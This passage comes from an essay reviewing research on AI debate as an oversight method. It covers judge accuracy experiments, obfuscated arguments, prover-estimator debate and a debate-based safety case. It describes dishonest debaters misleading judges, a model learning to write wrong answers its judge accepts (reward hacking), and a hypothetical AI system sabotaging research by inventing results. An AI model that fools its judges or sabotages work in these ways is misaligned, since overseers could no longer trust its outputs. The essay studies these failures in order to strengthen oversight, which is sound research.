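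Suppose the judges reject 16 of the 20 flawed arguments and 6 of the 20 sound ones. The format then catches 80% of the flawed arguments and wrongly rejects 30% of the sound ones. Both figures are necessary, because a panel that rejected everything would catch every error. They also let a reader work out how much to trust a verdict without inventing win rates. Of the 18 arguments that win, 14 are sound, and of the 22 that lose, 6 are sound. A reader who started out 50% confident in an argument should therefore be about 78% confident if it wins its debate and about 27% confident if it loses.

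Judges can reach the correct verdict by luck, so they should also have to identify the step that failed. The organizers should count how often they name the planted error, separately from how often their verdict is correct. If the judges rejected 16 flawed arguments but found the real error in only 9, they rejected the other 7 for some other reason, perhaps a weak speaker. Another group of judges should read the same arguments alone for the same length of time. If they do as well as the judges who heard the debate, the debate has not improved the judging.

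Barnes and colleagues wanted judges of their physics debates to identify the correct answer more than 90% of the time, after no more than ten minutes with the debate. They also looked for problems that the debaters understand well but attentive judges often get wrong without help, and that have no single decisive argument for the right answer. Planted errors should meet similar conditions. They should be too hard for a judge to spot unaided, but possible for a specialist to find in the time allowed.

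Forty debates are a lot to organize and would still give only a rough estimate of the detection rate. With 16 successes in 20, the true rate could plausibly lie between 58% and 92%. Recording each debate and showing it to several panels would reduce the uncertainty about the judges but not about the teams, since every panel would see the same performance.

The hardest part is applying the result to alignment, where nobody has a stock of arguments known to be sound. One way around this is to plant an additional error in some copies of a real argument. In a doctored version of Carlsmith's report, the evidence for the third premise might concern AI systems that gather resources harmlessly, while the later premises need systems that seize control. The original may have flaws of its own, so a team that defeats it has not necessarily raised a false alarm. But if judges reject the doctored version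 no more often than the original, the format is missing errors of that kind. If they reject it more often, the detection rate probably still overstates how often real debates would catch errors, because a planted error is one that somebody has already thought of.

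## Do debates lead judges to the right answer?

Several research groups have run experiments close to the control with planted errors, but with short questions instead of long arguments. One side defends the known correct answer to a question, the other defends a wrong one, and the researchers count how often a judge who doesn't know the answer picks the right side. Most of these groups hope debate will help people supervise AI systems that know more than they do, but the results bear on any debate in which the judge knows less than the debaters.

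### Arguing about a story the judge cannot read

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) is the main test with human debaters. It recruited 19 people at New York University, 12 of them from its debate team, who took turns as debaters and judges. The questions came from a reading test on science fiction stories of about 28,000 characters each, and most readers who had only 45 seconds with the story got them wrong. Both debaters could read the story. The judge saw only the question, two possible answers, the debaters' arguments and short quotations that the software marked as genuine.

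After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue. The judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. Before that deduction, a judge who gave the correct answer 80% scored −0.32, one who gave it 50% scored −1, and one who gave it 1% scored −6.6. Under this rule, judges do best over many debates by reporting what they believe, because a confident mistake lowers their score so much.

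For comparison, the researchers used consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer unopposed. The adviser had a 50% chance of being assigned the wrong answer, and the judge could ask questions. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. If the two formats were equally accurate, a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in 25. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds against 4.0 for consultancies. The comparison was not perfectly controlled, since the researchers added consultancy four months after they began collecting debates and the group of debaters changed along the way.

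Michael and colleagues also read the debates that judges got wrong and listed the reasons, often several for one debate. In 46% of them, the honest debater failed to use important evidence from the story. In 38%, the honest debater made a clear argument that the judge missed. In 25%, the judge stopped after a single round, before either side could answer the other, and in 8% the judge changed their mind and stopped at once. The researchers blamed rhetoric and style in only 8%. Organizers can prevent the early stops by fixing the number of rounds, but they can't do much about an honest team that overlooks its best evidence.

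Judges were also too sure of themselves. When they were at least 95% confident after a human debate, they were right 88% of the time.

When the researchers replaced the human debaters with GPT-4, OpenAI's best language model at the time, debate's advantage disappeared. Judges were right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies. GPT-4 quoted too little of the story, repeated quotations and often failed to answer its opponent. An opponent is also most useful when the other side argues well for the wrong answer, and GPT-4 did this less well than humans. Judges reached the right answer in 87% of the consultancies in which GPT-4 defended the wrong one, compared with 60% when a human did.

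### Better models, and a harder comparison

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got much better results from models on the same reading test. Their debaters, copies of the newer GPT-4-Turbo, wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a separate step picked the most persuasive one. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. Language-model judges were right 76%, 54% and 48% of the time, respectively.

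Human judges who could question the debaters after each round did no better than judges who only read the transcript. This surprised the researchers, who had expected judges to steer the debate toward whatever they were unsure about. The result is only weak evidence against cross-examination, because in cross-examination an opponent who knows the story asks the questions.

Khan and colleagues then varied how persuasive the models were. In consultancy, more persuasive advisers made judges less accurate. Judges became more accurate in debate when both sides grew more persuasive, because each debater gained more from the extra skill when defending the right answer. The researchers warned that their results depended on the verified quotations. Without them, the debater with the wrong answer could have invented a different story in which its answer was right, and the judge would have had no way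 to tell.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested whether the benefit extended beyond questions about stories the judge could not read. They used 128 questions from each of nine sets, on subjects including mathematics, logic and graduate-level science. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters and advisers, and four models of varying ability played the judge. In three of the sets, the debaters had an article that the judge could not see. In the other six, the judge had the same material as the debaters, so in most comparisons its only disadvantage was being a less capable model.

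Debate beat consultancy in every set of questions. When the judge could not see the article, debate usually also beat a judge answering alone, but judges did best when they could read the article themselves. When nothing was hidden, debate added little or nothing. On the questions without images or articles, GPT-3.5 did somewhat better after a debate than alone, and Gemini 1.0 Pro's improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The weakest judge and the judge as capable as the debaters both became less accurate with debate.

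### Why consultancy is easy to beat

In these consultancies, the experimenters give half of the advisers a wrong answer to defend, so a judge who believes every adviser scores exactly 50%, however much the advisers know. Most advisers outside a laboratory are right more often than that. Kenton and colleagues also analysed separately the consultancies in which the model defended the answer it would have chosen itself. On the questions without images or articles, the model had chosen correctly 84% of the time, so a judge who always agreed with it would have scored 84%.

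That judge would also have accepted all the adviser's mistakes. The real judges nearly did too, because they found the adviser about equally convincing whether it had chosen the right or wrong answer. When a second model had to argue for the opposite answer, the judges caught many more of the wrong choices, but they also rejected some of the right ones. For anyone who wants to find errors in an argument, this result is better evidence than the gap in overall accuracy.

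*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares consultancy to a common situation, in which a person decides whether to accept a single model's answer. It also notes that many of the errors in human consultancies arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. But people who want to assess Carlsmith's report do not have to rely on one adviser who may be lying, because they can read the report and its published reviews. For them, the relevant comparison is between hearing a debate and studying the same material alone, and debate has a much weaker record on that comparison.

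The difference between a hidden story and a hard problem explains much of this. A judge who has not read the story lacks facts, and once a debater quotes the passage in which the captain admits sinking the ship, the judge understands it as well as the debater does. A judge who lacks expertise may have every document and still be unable to tell a good inference from a bad one, so another quotation won't necessarily help. Most judges of a debate about AI alignment will be in this second position, because the research papers are largely public but it is hard to know whether an experiment on today's models is evidence about superintelligence.

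### Judges who already have an opinion

The judges in the story experiments had no reason to prefer either answer, but almost anyone judging a debate about AI risk would start with a reason to prefer one.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on COVID-19, a subject on which people had strong views. Thirty-four people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 skeptics judged factual claims that experts had checked against scientific articles. Either two copies of GPT-4o argued over the claim, or one copy acted as an adviser. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 sessions with an adviser.

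The benefit of debate over consultancy came mainly from judges with mainstream beliefs, whose final accuracy was about 15 percentage points higher after debates than after consultancies. Much of this gap arose because debates misled these judges less often, turning a correct answer into a wrong one in 9% of cases, compared with 23% for consultancies. Skeptics improved by 7 points after debates and 5 after consultancies, and the difference in their final accuracy between the two formats could easily be chance.

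Debate left both groups overconfident. The Brier score, a standard measure of calibration, averages the squared gap between the stated probability and the truth, so lower is better and a judge who always says 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Their probabilities after a debate were only slightly more useful than always saying 50%, even though their answers were right 70% of the time.

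A newer experiment with a stronger model found a similar pattern, but with lower accuracy. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a false general belief, for example that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. Each person then chose between a true and a false claim that depended on that belief, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debate. In the consultancy group, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

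The improvement after debate is statistically significant, but 57.6% accuracy is not clearly better than a coin toss with so few judges (about 92, inferred from the percentages). The debate group also started ten percentage points lower than the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve.

| Experiment, with human judges | After debate | After consultancy | Before or without help |
|---|---|---|---|
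| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | 84% | 74% | about 50% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters | 78% | 80% | about 50% |
| Khan and colleagues | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 70% | 60% | 63% and 61% |
| Carro and colleagues | 58% | 49% | 41% and 51% |

*Where the last column has two figures, they are for the debate group and the consultancy group.*

In four of the five rows, judges are more accurate after a debate than after consultancy by nine or ten points, but their accuracy after a debate ranges from 58% to 88%. The questions and debaters differ too much for a strict comparison. Still, accuracy after a debate was lowest in the two experiments where judges already had their own beliefs, as they would in a debate about alignment.

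Carro and colleagues also tried panels of judges. When they combined the judges' separate answers by majority vote, accuracy went from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, and giving more weight to confident judges raised the final figure to 65.3%. People who discussed the debate in small groups were no more accurate after talking (62.2%) than before (63.0%), which supports the rule that judges should record their decisions before they speak to one another.

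### Current models as judges and critics

Carro and colleagues showed the same debates to language models that were weaker than the debaters, and debate helped few of them. When the models started without a planted belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this drop could be chance, and the small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Two Gemini models and GPT-4o showed no significant change.

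*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) dropped the assigned sides. One model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. The comparison format had no critic, and the first model defended its own solution. Since the model didn't have to lie, this format is a fairer test than the usual consultancy.

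The experiment tested five pairs of models and measured the judge's performance by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect solutions. The critic raised this score by 14 to 16 points in three pairs, including one in which Claude Opus 4.6 argued and Opus 4.5 judged, and made no detectable difference in the other two. Most of the improvement came from judges approving fewer wrong solutions.

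Elasky and colleagues found that in the three pairs where debate helped, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did far less of its own checking once a critic had spoken. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the same could plausibly happen with human judges. A panel that hears a famous researcher attack a premise may note the disagreement without checking whether the objection is right.

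A single critique produced nearly all of the benefit, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference. Kenton and colleagues had likewise found in 2024 that three rounds were no better than one. Programming may be a special case, because a critic can often show that a program is wrong with one input that makes it fail. An objection to one of Carlsmith's premises is rarely that decisive, and the defenders' reply may be the most informative part of the debate.

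In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model to debate. The model practiced solving mathematics problems, and a weaker model judged its answers without seeing the solutions. Without an opponent, the model gradually learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer and raised the model's best accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. Grading the model against the true answers during training gave 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap.

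This worked only after the researchers limited the length of the critic's replies. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. A limit of up to 150 words fixed this but sometimes left the critic too little room to explain a real error. The OpenAI researchers faced the same trade-off with their 250-character arguments.

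### How much does presentation matter?

Michael and colleagues attributed few errors to style, but their debaters were trying to win on a question of fact and their judges had practice. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) deliberately changed the style. They had models debate which of two suspects was guilty in four detective stories with known culprits. They then rewrote one side's speeches to add jargon, logical fallacies or extra length, or to put more emphasis on information the judge had already heard. Each of 369 people judged one debate.

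The rewriting moved verdicts toward the altered side by 8.6 points on average, whether that side was right or wrong. Estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7 to 11 points, but there was too little data to establish an effect for any one of them. The average probably overstates the effect of ordinary rhetoric, because the researchers kept only rewritten debates that had changed at least one AI judge's verdict. Only 30% of the participants could identify the altered side, and those who could were less likely to vote for it.

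Liu and colleagues also report that judges were right 63% of the time when the side with the true culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. That side always spoke first in two of the stories and always second in the other two, so the gap could come from the speaking order or from one pair of stories being harder. An experiment that ran each story in both orders could distinguish these explanations.

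Judges who cited physical evidence for their decision were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who relied on other things, such as motive. The judges who cited physical evidence may just have been better judges. Even so, asking every judge to name the deciding piece of evidence has little downside for organizers.

### What debating does to the debaters

A debate might also help by changing the minds of the debaters, who know the material better than any judge. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) tested this at four international university debating competitions, where debaters learned their motion and randomly assigned side 15 minutes before speaking. The researchers surveyed 473 debaters at the start of the tournament and just before and after each debate, and paid them for accurate answers.

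One set of questions were about facts that would help one side, such as whether more than 35% of British respondents to a 2018 survey thought the Schengen Area had more disadvantages than advantages for their country. At the start of the tournament, future supporters and opponents of a motion gave the same answers. After 15 minutes of preparation, their answers differed by 7.2 percentage points, with each side leaning toward the facts that suited it. The debaters also estimated the chance that the teams supporting the motion would win most of the other debates on it, which measures confidence in the case rather than in their own speaking. The two sides' estimates differed by 5.9 points.

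An hour of debate did not undo either effect. Afterwards the gap in factual beliefs was 5.1 points and the gap in confidence was 7.9, and neither change was large enough to distinguish from chance. The study had a 79% chance of detecting a halving of the gap in beliefs, so it could have missed a more modest convergence. The debaters could name more arguments for the other side than before, so they had been listening. Disagreement along political lines shrank during the debates, perhaps because many people were arguing against their own politics, but the disagreement created by the assignment persisted. Most of the effect on factual beliefs was still there the next day.

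Debaters with more than the median years of experience shifted their factual beliefs less than half as much as the others did, but their confidence shifted just as much. Raising the prize for accuracy from 5 to 50 euros made no clear difference. Schwardmann and colleagues point out that the effects are only about a fifth as large as those in laboratory studies.

Small shifts in opinion matter more in a chain argument because the premises' probabilities are multiplied together. Suppose two teams start with Carlsmith's 2021 figures, and preparation moves each team 3.6 points toward its own side on every premise, leaving them 7.2 points apart on each. The defenders' total would rise from 5.1% to 7.4%, and the attackers' would fall to 3.5%. One team's estimate of the risk would be more than twice the other's, even though neither had learned anything about AI. Teams that swap sides between debates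 would at least prepare both cases, but organizers should not treat a debater's opinion after the event as a neutral expert's.

### Skill against truth

Debating skill affects the verdict, as anyone who organizes tournaments assumes. Khan and colleagues measured it among models by having 20 versions of their debaters argue against one another. They gave each a rating on the Elo scale, which chess players use, where the chance that the first debater beats the second depends on the difference between their ratings:

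1 / (1 + 10^((second rating − first rating) / 400))

The most persuasive versions kept winning against new opponents. A debater's underlying model was the best predictor of a high rating, and arguing for the correct answer also raised its rating. Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that arguing for the correct answer also helped across a wider range of questions, but this advantage did not grow as clearly with the debaters' skill.

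These findings are consistent once we account for the teams' relative skill. Suppose, using an invented figure, that having the right answer adds 50 points to a debater's rating. Between equally skilled debaters, the one with the right answer would win 57% of the time. If the opponent were 150 points more skilled, that would fall to 36%. Khan and colleagues' most encouraging result, that more persuasive debaters make judges more accurate, comes from debates between copies of the same model, which are more evenly matched than human teams ever are.

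Schwardmann and colleagues also found that human debaters whose beliefs happened to agree with their assigned side received higher scores from adjudicators. This gives some support to the worry that assigning sides produces weaker advocacy, and it means that a random draw can favor the team whose beliefs better match its side.

### Do people reason better against an opponent?

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber offer a general reason to expect debate to work. In *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), they argue that people are lazy and one-sided when they produce arguments but more demanding when they evaluate somebody else's. Someone thinking alone looks for reasons to support what they already believe and stops at the first that seems good enough. When people who disagree argue with each other, each person's bias is useful because it makes them look hard for weaknesses that the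 others have missed.

Their best-known evidence is a puzzle with four cards that show E, K, 4 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and people are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". The answer is E and 7, since a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, but most people choose E and 4. Only about one person in ten solves the puzzle alone, but most small groups reach the right answer when they discuss it.

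Mercier and Sperber explain the pattern by proposing that reasoning evolved mainly to help people justify themselves and persuade others, and to help listeners decide whom to believe. In the blog post *persuasion and self persuasion* (2020), two of the tournament researchers present their study as a test of the related idea that the need to argue drives people's beliefs. The debaters' shift toward their assigned side fits this account.

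Mercier and Sperber's evolutionary claim is open to doubt. Arguments can persuade only if listeners already respond to good reasons, and the ability to follow reasons would have helped someone tracking an animal or repairing a tool alone. Reasoning may therefore have evolved for solving problems and been used for persuasion later. A person can reject the evolutionary claim and still accept their finding about groups, which is the part that matters for a debate.

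That finding is limited because anyone who sees why the 7 matters can explain it to the others in a sentence, and they will recognize that it is right. Discussion quickly spreads a solution of this kind. The groups in Carro and colleagues' experiment had no such demonstration for a disputed claim about technology, and discussion did not make them more accurate.

### Questions with an answer key

Every experiment here needed a correct answer to score the judges against. That answer came from the text of a story, a reference solution, a program's test results or the findings of experts. The researchers also removed unclear cases. For the story questions, Michael et al. and Khan et al. kept only those on which every reader with unlimited time had agreed. The accuracy figures therefore describe questions on which informed people agree once they have the evidence.

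Most premises in an alignment argument, unlike the questions in the story experiments, have no answer that anyone can look up. Researchers who have read the same papers still disagree about how hard it is to build a powerful system that never seeks power in unintended ways. For a premise about events up to 2070, the answer may come too late to be useful. Some smaller claims within the premises can be checked, such as whether an experiment found what a team says it found, and debates about those claims are fairly close to the story experiments. On the rest, the team that is right may have no decisive passage to quote, and the judges cannot find out afterwards whether they chose the wrong side.

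## Can a false step stay hidden in a long argument?

A judge can examine the reasoning behind a premise even when nobody can look up whether the premise is true. But a long argument may contain more reasoning than any judge has time to check. The theory of AI debate began with the hope that the judge would need to check only one small piece of the argument, as long as two capable opponents chose that piece.

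### Splitting an argument until the judge can check it

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate* to train AI systems by having two of them argue before a human judge and rewarding the winner. One system, the defender, supports an answer with several smaller claims, and the other, the attacker, picks the one that looks weakest. The defender then supports that claim with still smaller ones, and the two repeat the process until they disagree about something the judge can check unaided. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as a question for experiments.

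Their clearest example is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims there are 78,499 primes below a million, which is one too many. She must also say how many lie below 500,000. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half of the range is wrong, and Bob says which half. Alice divides that half in two, Bob chooses again, and after about 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to add, subtract and test whether that number is prime.

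The judge ignores nearly all of the range, but can still trust the result because Bob was free to steer the debate to wherever Alice's case was weakest. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. A beginner can't evaluate a professional's moves, but can watch two professionals play one game, count the score and learn which is probably stronger.

They also measured the method's power using complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time and memory a computer needs to solve them. They replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, whose running time stays manageable as questions get longer. Doubling the length of a question might make such an algorithm eight times slower, but adding one character would not double its running time.

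This judge alone can answer only questions that are easy to solve. If an adviser supplies a solution, the judge can also handle questions in the class NP, whose solutions may be hard to find but are easy to check, such as a very large sudoku. Each further reply from an opponent lets the judge handle more questions. If the number of replies can grow with the length of the question, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with limited memory but unlimited time. One such problem is whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of moves.

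This result assumes that both debaters play perfectly and that the judge makes no mistake about the final claim. On hard problems, perfect play may take unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues described their complexity results as "analogies only". The counting example depends on the same assumptions, since Bob can be sure of choosing the correct half only if he knows how many primes each half contains.

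Their one experiment was much simpler. Two programs took turns revealing pixels from a picture of a handwritten digit to a third program, which had to name the digit. With six pixels revealed, debate raised the third program's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. Nobody could dispute what a pixel showed, so the experiment is closer to the hidden-story tests, where the judge lacked facts, than to a dispute over a difficult inference.

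### What went wrong in the physics debates

Barnes and colleagues ran physics debates at OpenAI to find out whether this works with people. They report that evasive answers and shifting definitions caused trouble, but also that the dishonest debater often gained control of how the judge thought about the problem. This debater would divide the problem up in a misleading way, then make claims that were individually true but led to the wrong answer. The honest debater spent the time attacking this analysis and never presented a better one.

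The researchers responded by requiring each debater to make a case as well as attack the other's. They also considered formal styles of argument and advance commitments before settling on narrowing the debate round by round. Dishonest debaters found ways around these rules too, and *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, December 2020) lists further fixes.

| Dishonest tactic | Rule meant to stop it |
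|---|---|
| Avoid questions about the weak part of a case | Each side states separate claims, and the next round concerns one of them |
| Make true claims that are misleading together | The opponent can dispute whether the claims support the answer |
| Change what a term means | The opponent can question an earlier copy of the debater, or a teammate |
| Keep returning to the same question | A debater pays part of their score to choose the next topic |
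| Overstate a probability | Debaters earn points for accurate probabilities instead of wins |

The last rule matters for any debate about risk. Suppose one debater gives an event a 99.99% chance and the other gives the correct figure, 98%. If the win goes to whoever came closer, the debater who exaggerates will win 98 times out of 100, because that is how often the event happens. A logarithmic score, like the one for judges in the New York University experiment, penalizes the exaggerated figure so heavily the other two times that the correct figure does better on average.

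None of these rules helps an honest debater who doesn't know where the error is. Barnes met this problem while arguing both sides of a question about how far water would squirt from two pipes. An argument from Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, seemed to show that water would squirt farther from one pipe. Barnes could not find the faulty step but was fairly sure the conclusion was wrong, because without friction such a difference would make a perpetual motion machine possible. The perpetual motion argument might have persuaded a judge anyway. But the researchers wanted each verdict to depend on one small claim, because they doubted that judges could weigh two whole arguments on a subject they did not understand.

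### Errors that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem. An obfuscated argument is a long argument with an error that neither the judge nor the opponent can find. The person making the argument may not know where the error is either.

Suppose Alice falsely claims that a number with hundreds of digits is prime. A quick test can show that the number is not prime without revealing what divides it, and finding a divisor can be practically impossible. Alice splits the range where the smallest divisor could lie into 64 parts and claims, for each part, that the divisor is not there. Bob has run the quick test, so he knows that exactly one of her 64 claims is false, but not which one. If he defends his answer by proving that the test works, Alice can reply that his proof must contain a mistake but that she can't say where.

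Barnes and Christiano thought a judge could learn to distrust this trick, because checking a short proof is clearly easier than finding a divisor. Their physics arguments were harder to tell apart. To defend a wrong answer, a debater picks a related claim that would be true if the answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater then argues that the claim is true and that it supports the answer, and defends each of these points in the same way. Each repetition spreads the error over more claims, until every claim looks almost certain.

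Honest arguments looked much the same. When the researchers mapped two of them, they reached about 30 claims before working out half of the argument. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on the smallest claims, and the researchers considered this unreasonable.

There is less evidence for this than for the accuracy results in the story experiments. Barnes and Christiano believed they could build such an argument for every physics question they were studying, but they published only a handful of examples and no success rates. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the reply was that nobody had tested this systematically.

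### Fifty steps and five checks

Some arithmetic shows why such errors are hard to catch. Suppose a chain argument has 50 steps, each with an independent 1% chance of being false. No step looks suspicious, but the chance that all of them are true is only about 61%:

0.99^50 ≈ 0.61

Suppose that exactly one of the argument's 50 steps is false. If the judges have time to check five steps at random, they will find the false one 10% of the time. If the attackers must instead narrow the debate to a single step, and can only guess which one, they will find it 2% of the time.

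When the judges find nothing wrong, they also learn very little. In the example with independent 1% risks, if five steps turn out to be correct, 45 remain unchecked, and the judges' confidence in the whole chain should rise only from 61% to 64%. A defending team could truthfully announce that its opponents had examined five steps and found no mistake, but this would be almost no evidence that the argument was sound.

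An attacking team might reply that any 50-step argument probably has an error somewhere, but it could say the same about a sound one. Judges who accept this reply will reject every long argument, and judges who insist on seeing the error will accept the obfuscated ones. Yudkowsky's complaint that a skeptic can make anything look unlikely by listing more stages raised the same difficulty.

Arguments that can tolerate some errors are much easier to test. Suppose an argument with 50 steps fails only if at least ten are false. When it does fail, checking five steps at random will find a false one at least 69% of the time. Convergent arguments often have this property.

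A reader suggested another solution, which is to write the whole argument down so that the attackers can search it before the debate. One of the researchers replied that this works, but only if the argument is short enough to write out in language the judge can follow. That is much less than originally hoped, because the 2018 theory covers arguments far too long for anyone to write down.

For a debate about AI alignment, that retreat may not matter much. Carlsmith's report is long, but a team can read all of it in a few days and mark every inference. A false step can still stay hidden when a single sentence in the report stands for much longer reasoning. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) describes how a computation that is short for an AI may become impossibly long when it has to be broken into steps that a human can judge. Barnes and Christiano saw the same problem in human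 experts, who often have good reason from experience to be 90% confident in an answer but cannot write an argument that would justify the same confidence to a layperson. An engineer's sense that deceptive AI systems would be hard to catch could be knowledge of this kind or a mistake, and the judges have no quick way to find out which.

### Asking for probabilities instead of the error

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) changed the attacker's task. The defender, called the prover, still divides a claim into smaller ones. The attacker, called the estimator, only has to state how likely each smaller claim is to be true, instead of finding the false one. The prover then picks a claim whose probability seems wrong and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim. In each round, the prover gains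 points by correctly predicting which way the estimator's new probabilities will disagree with its earlier one for that claim. In the last round, the judge's decision replaces the estimator's probabilities.

To see why this helps, suppose that Alice is the prover and that exactly one of her 50 steps is false. Bob says so: one step is false, and it could equally well be any of them. He therefore gives each step a 98% chance of being true and the conclusion no chance at all. If Alice picks a step and says that 98% is too low, she gains 0.02 points when the judge finds the step true and loses 0.98 when the judge finds it false. She doesn't know where her error is, so on average she gains nothing:

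(0.98 × 0.02) − (0.02 × 0.98) = 0

Bob can therefore defeat the argument without finding the error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved a general version of this for estimators that use somewhat more computing power than the prover. The computation the estimator needs grows exponentially with the number of claims in each round, so the guarantee is practical only if the prover divides each claim into a few parts rather than 50.

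The method works less well for honest provers. Suppose that all 50 of Alice's steps are true and Bob, now the dishonest one, still says that one is false. Alice can pick any step, say that a 98% probability is too low for it, and gain 0.02. But a prover with one false step would also gain 0.02 in 49 debates out of 50, so only a long series of debates would show the difference between them.

### What stability demands

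To guarantee that an honest prover does clearly better, Brown-Cohen and colleagues need the argument to be stable, which means that small errors in the supporting claims must have only a small effect on the conclusion. They measure this with a number, ρ (rho). If each supporting claim has at most a probability ε of being judged wrongly, then the conclusion must come out wrong with a probability of at most ρ times ε, even if the errors are connected in the worst possible way:

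P(wrong conclusion) ≤ ρ × ε

In the paper's example, the claim is that most studies support a drug, and two-thirds of them do. If there were 60 studies, 40 would be favorable, and at least ten of those would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, which gives ρ = 4. The other rows in the table follow from the same definition.

| Structure of the argument | ρ | Greatest chance of a wrong conclusion if ε is 1% |
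|---|---|---|
| Three true reasons, any one of which is enough | 1 | 1% |
| 40 favorable studies out of 60 | 4 | 4% |
| Chain of four true steps | 4 | 4% |
| Chain of 50 true steps | 50 | 50% |

A short chain is therefore acceptable, but the danger grows if each step depends on a chain of its own. If every claim rests on ten others and the argument is three levels deep, an attacker who guesses at each level will reach a single hidden error about once in 1,000 debates. If ρ is 4 at every level, prover-estimator debate needs roughly 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 debates to show a useful difference between honest and dishonest provers, ignoring constant factors. If the argument is a pure chain throughout, ρ is 10 at every level and prover-estimator debate has no advantage.

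An honest prover whose only argument is unstable will usually lose, even if the conclusion is true and the prover can answer every question about it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this drawback because their protocol can't distinguish true conclusions from false ones when the arguments for them are unstable. That is reasonable for training an AI system, where rejecting a correct answer usually does less harm than rewarding a wrong one. In a public debate about AI risk, the same approach would be biased against any warning that takes many steps to explain.

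Researchers are trying to relax the requirement that arguments be stable. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) starts from this limitation and proposes an "instance-optimal" protocol, meaning one that does about as well as possible on each particular problem.

### Are arguments about alignment stable?

Carlsmith's six premises form a chain, so ρ is 6, only a little worse than in the drug example. But the limit is useful only when the doubt about each premise is small, because six times ε exceeds 100% once ε passes about 17%. Carlsmith's doubts in 2021 ranged from 5% for the last premise to 60% for two of the others.

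The formal definition concerns claims that are either true or false, so it does not apply directly to a motion about a level of risk, but such a motion has the same weakness. If judges set each of Carlsmith's six estimates ten percentage points too low, the overall probability falls from 5.1% to 1.6%. If they set each ten points too high, with the last capped at 100%, it rises to 12.7%. Few people could say with confidence that an estimate of 40% should not be 50%, yet errors of this size could easily decide a debate on whether the risk is at least 5%.

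MIRI's case for extinction has four main claims, so ρ is 4. A reader with 2% doubt about each claim could be at least 92% confident in the conclusion, which is in line with MIRI's own figure. If the reader has 20% doubt about each, the chance that the conclusion is wrong could be as high as 80%. MIRI's argument is therefore stable enough for readers who are already nearly certain of each claim, but its critics dispute that the claims are nearly certain.

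The support beneath each claim may be more stable. If each of MIRI's three reasons for expecting wrong goals were sufficient alone, ρ would be 1 at that level. They probably aren't all sufficient, since carelessness at AI companies would matter much less if goals were easy to control. Like MIRI's takeover scenarios, the reasons may also share an assumption, for example that future systems will be trained with roughly today's methods.

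Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that important problems will resemble either mathematics or empirical science. In mathematics, every step matters, but a computer can check each one. In much of empirical science, the evidence is imprecise, but there is enough of it that a few bad studies don't change the conclusion. Many arguments about alignment depend on every step, as a proof does, but their steps are rough judgments that no computer can check.

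### What the safety case leaves unproved

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, have set out what else would have to be true for debate to make an AI system safe. Their paper, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), outlines a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Their imagined system does AI research inside a company. It works in a data center that has no outside connection and is reset by the company after each task. The danger they consider is that the system might sabotage the research, for example by inventing results.

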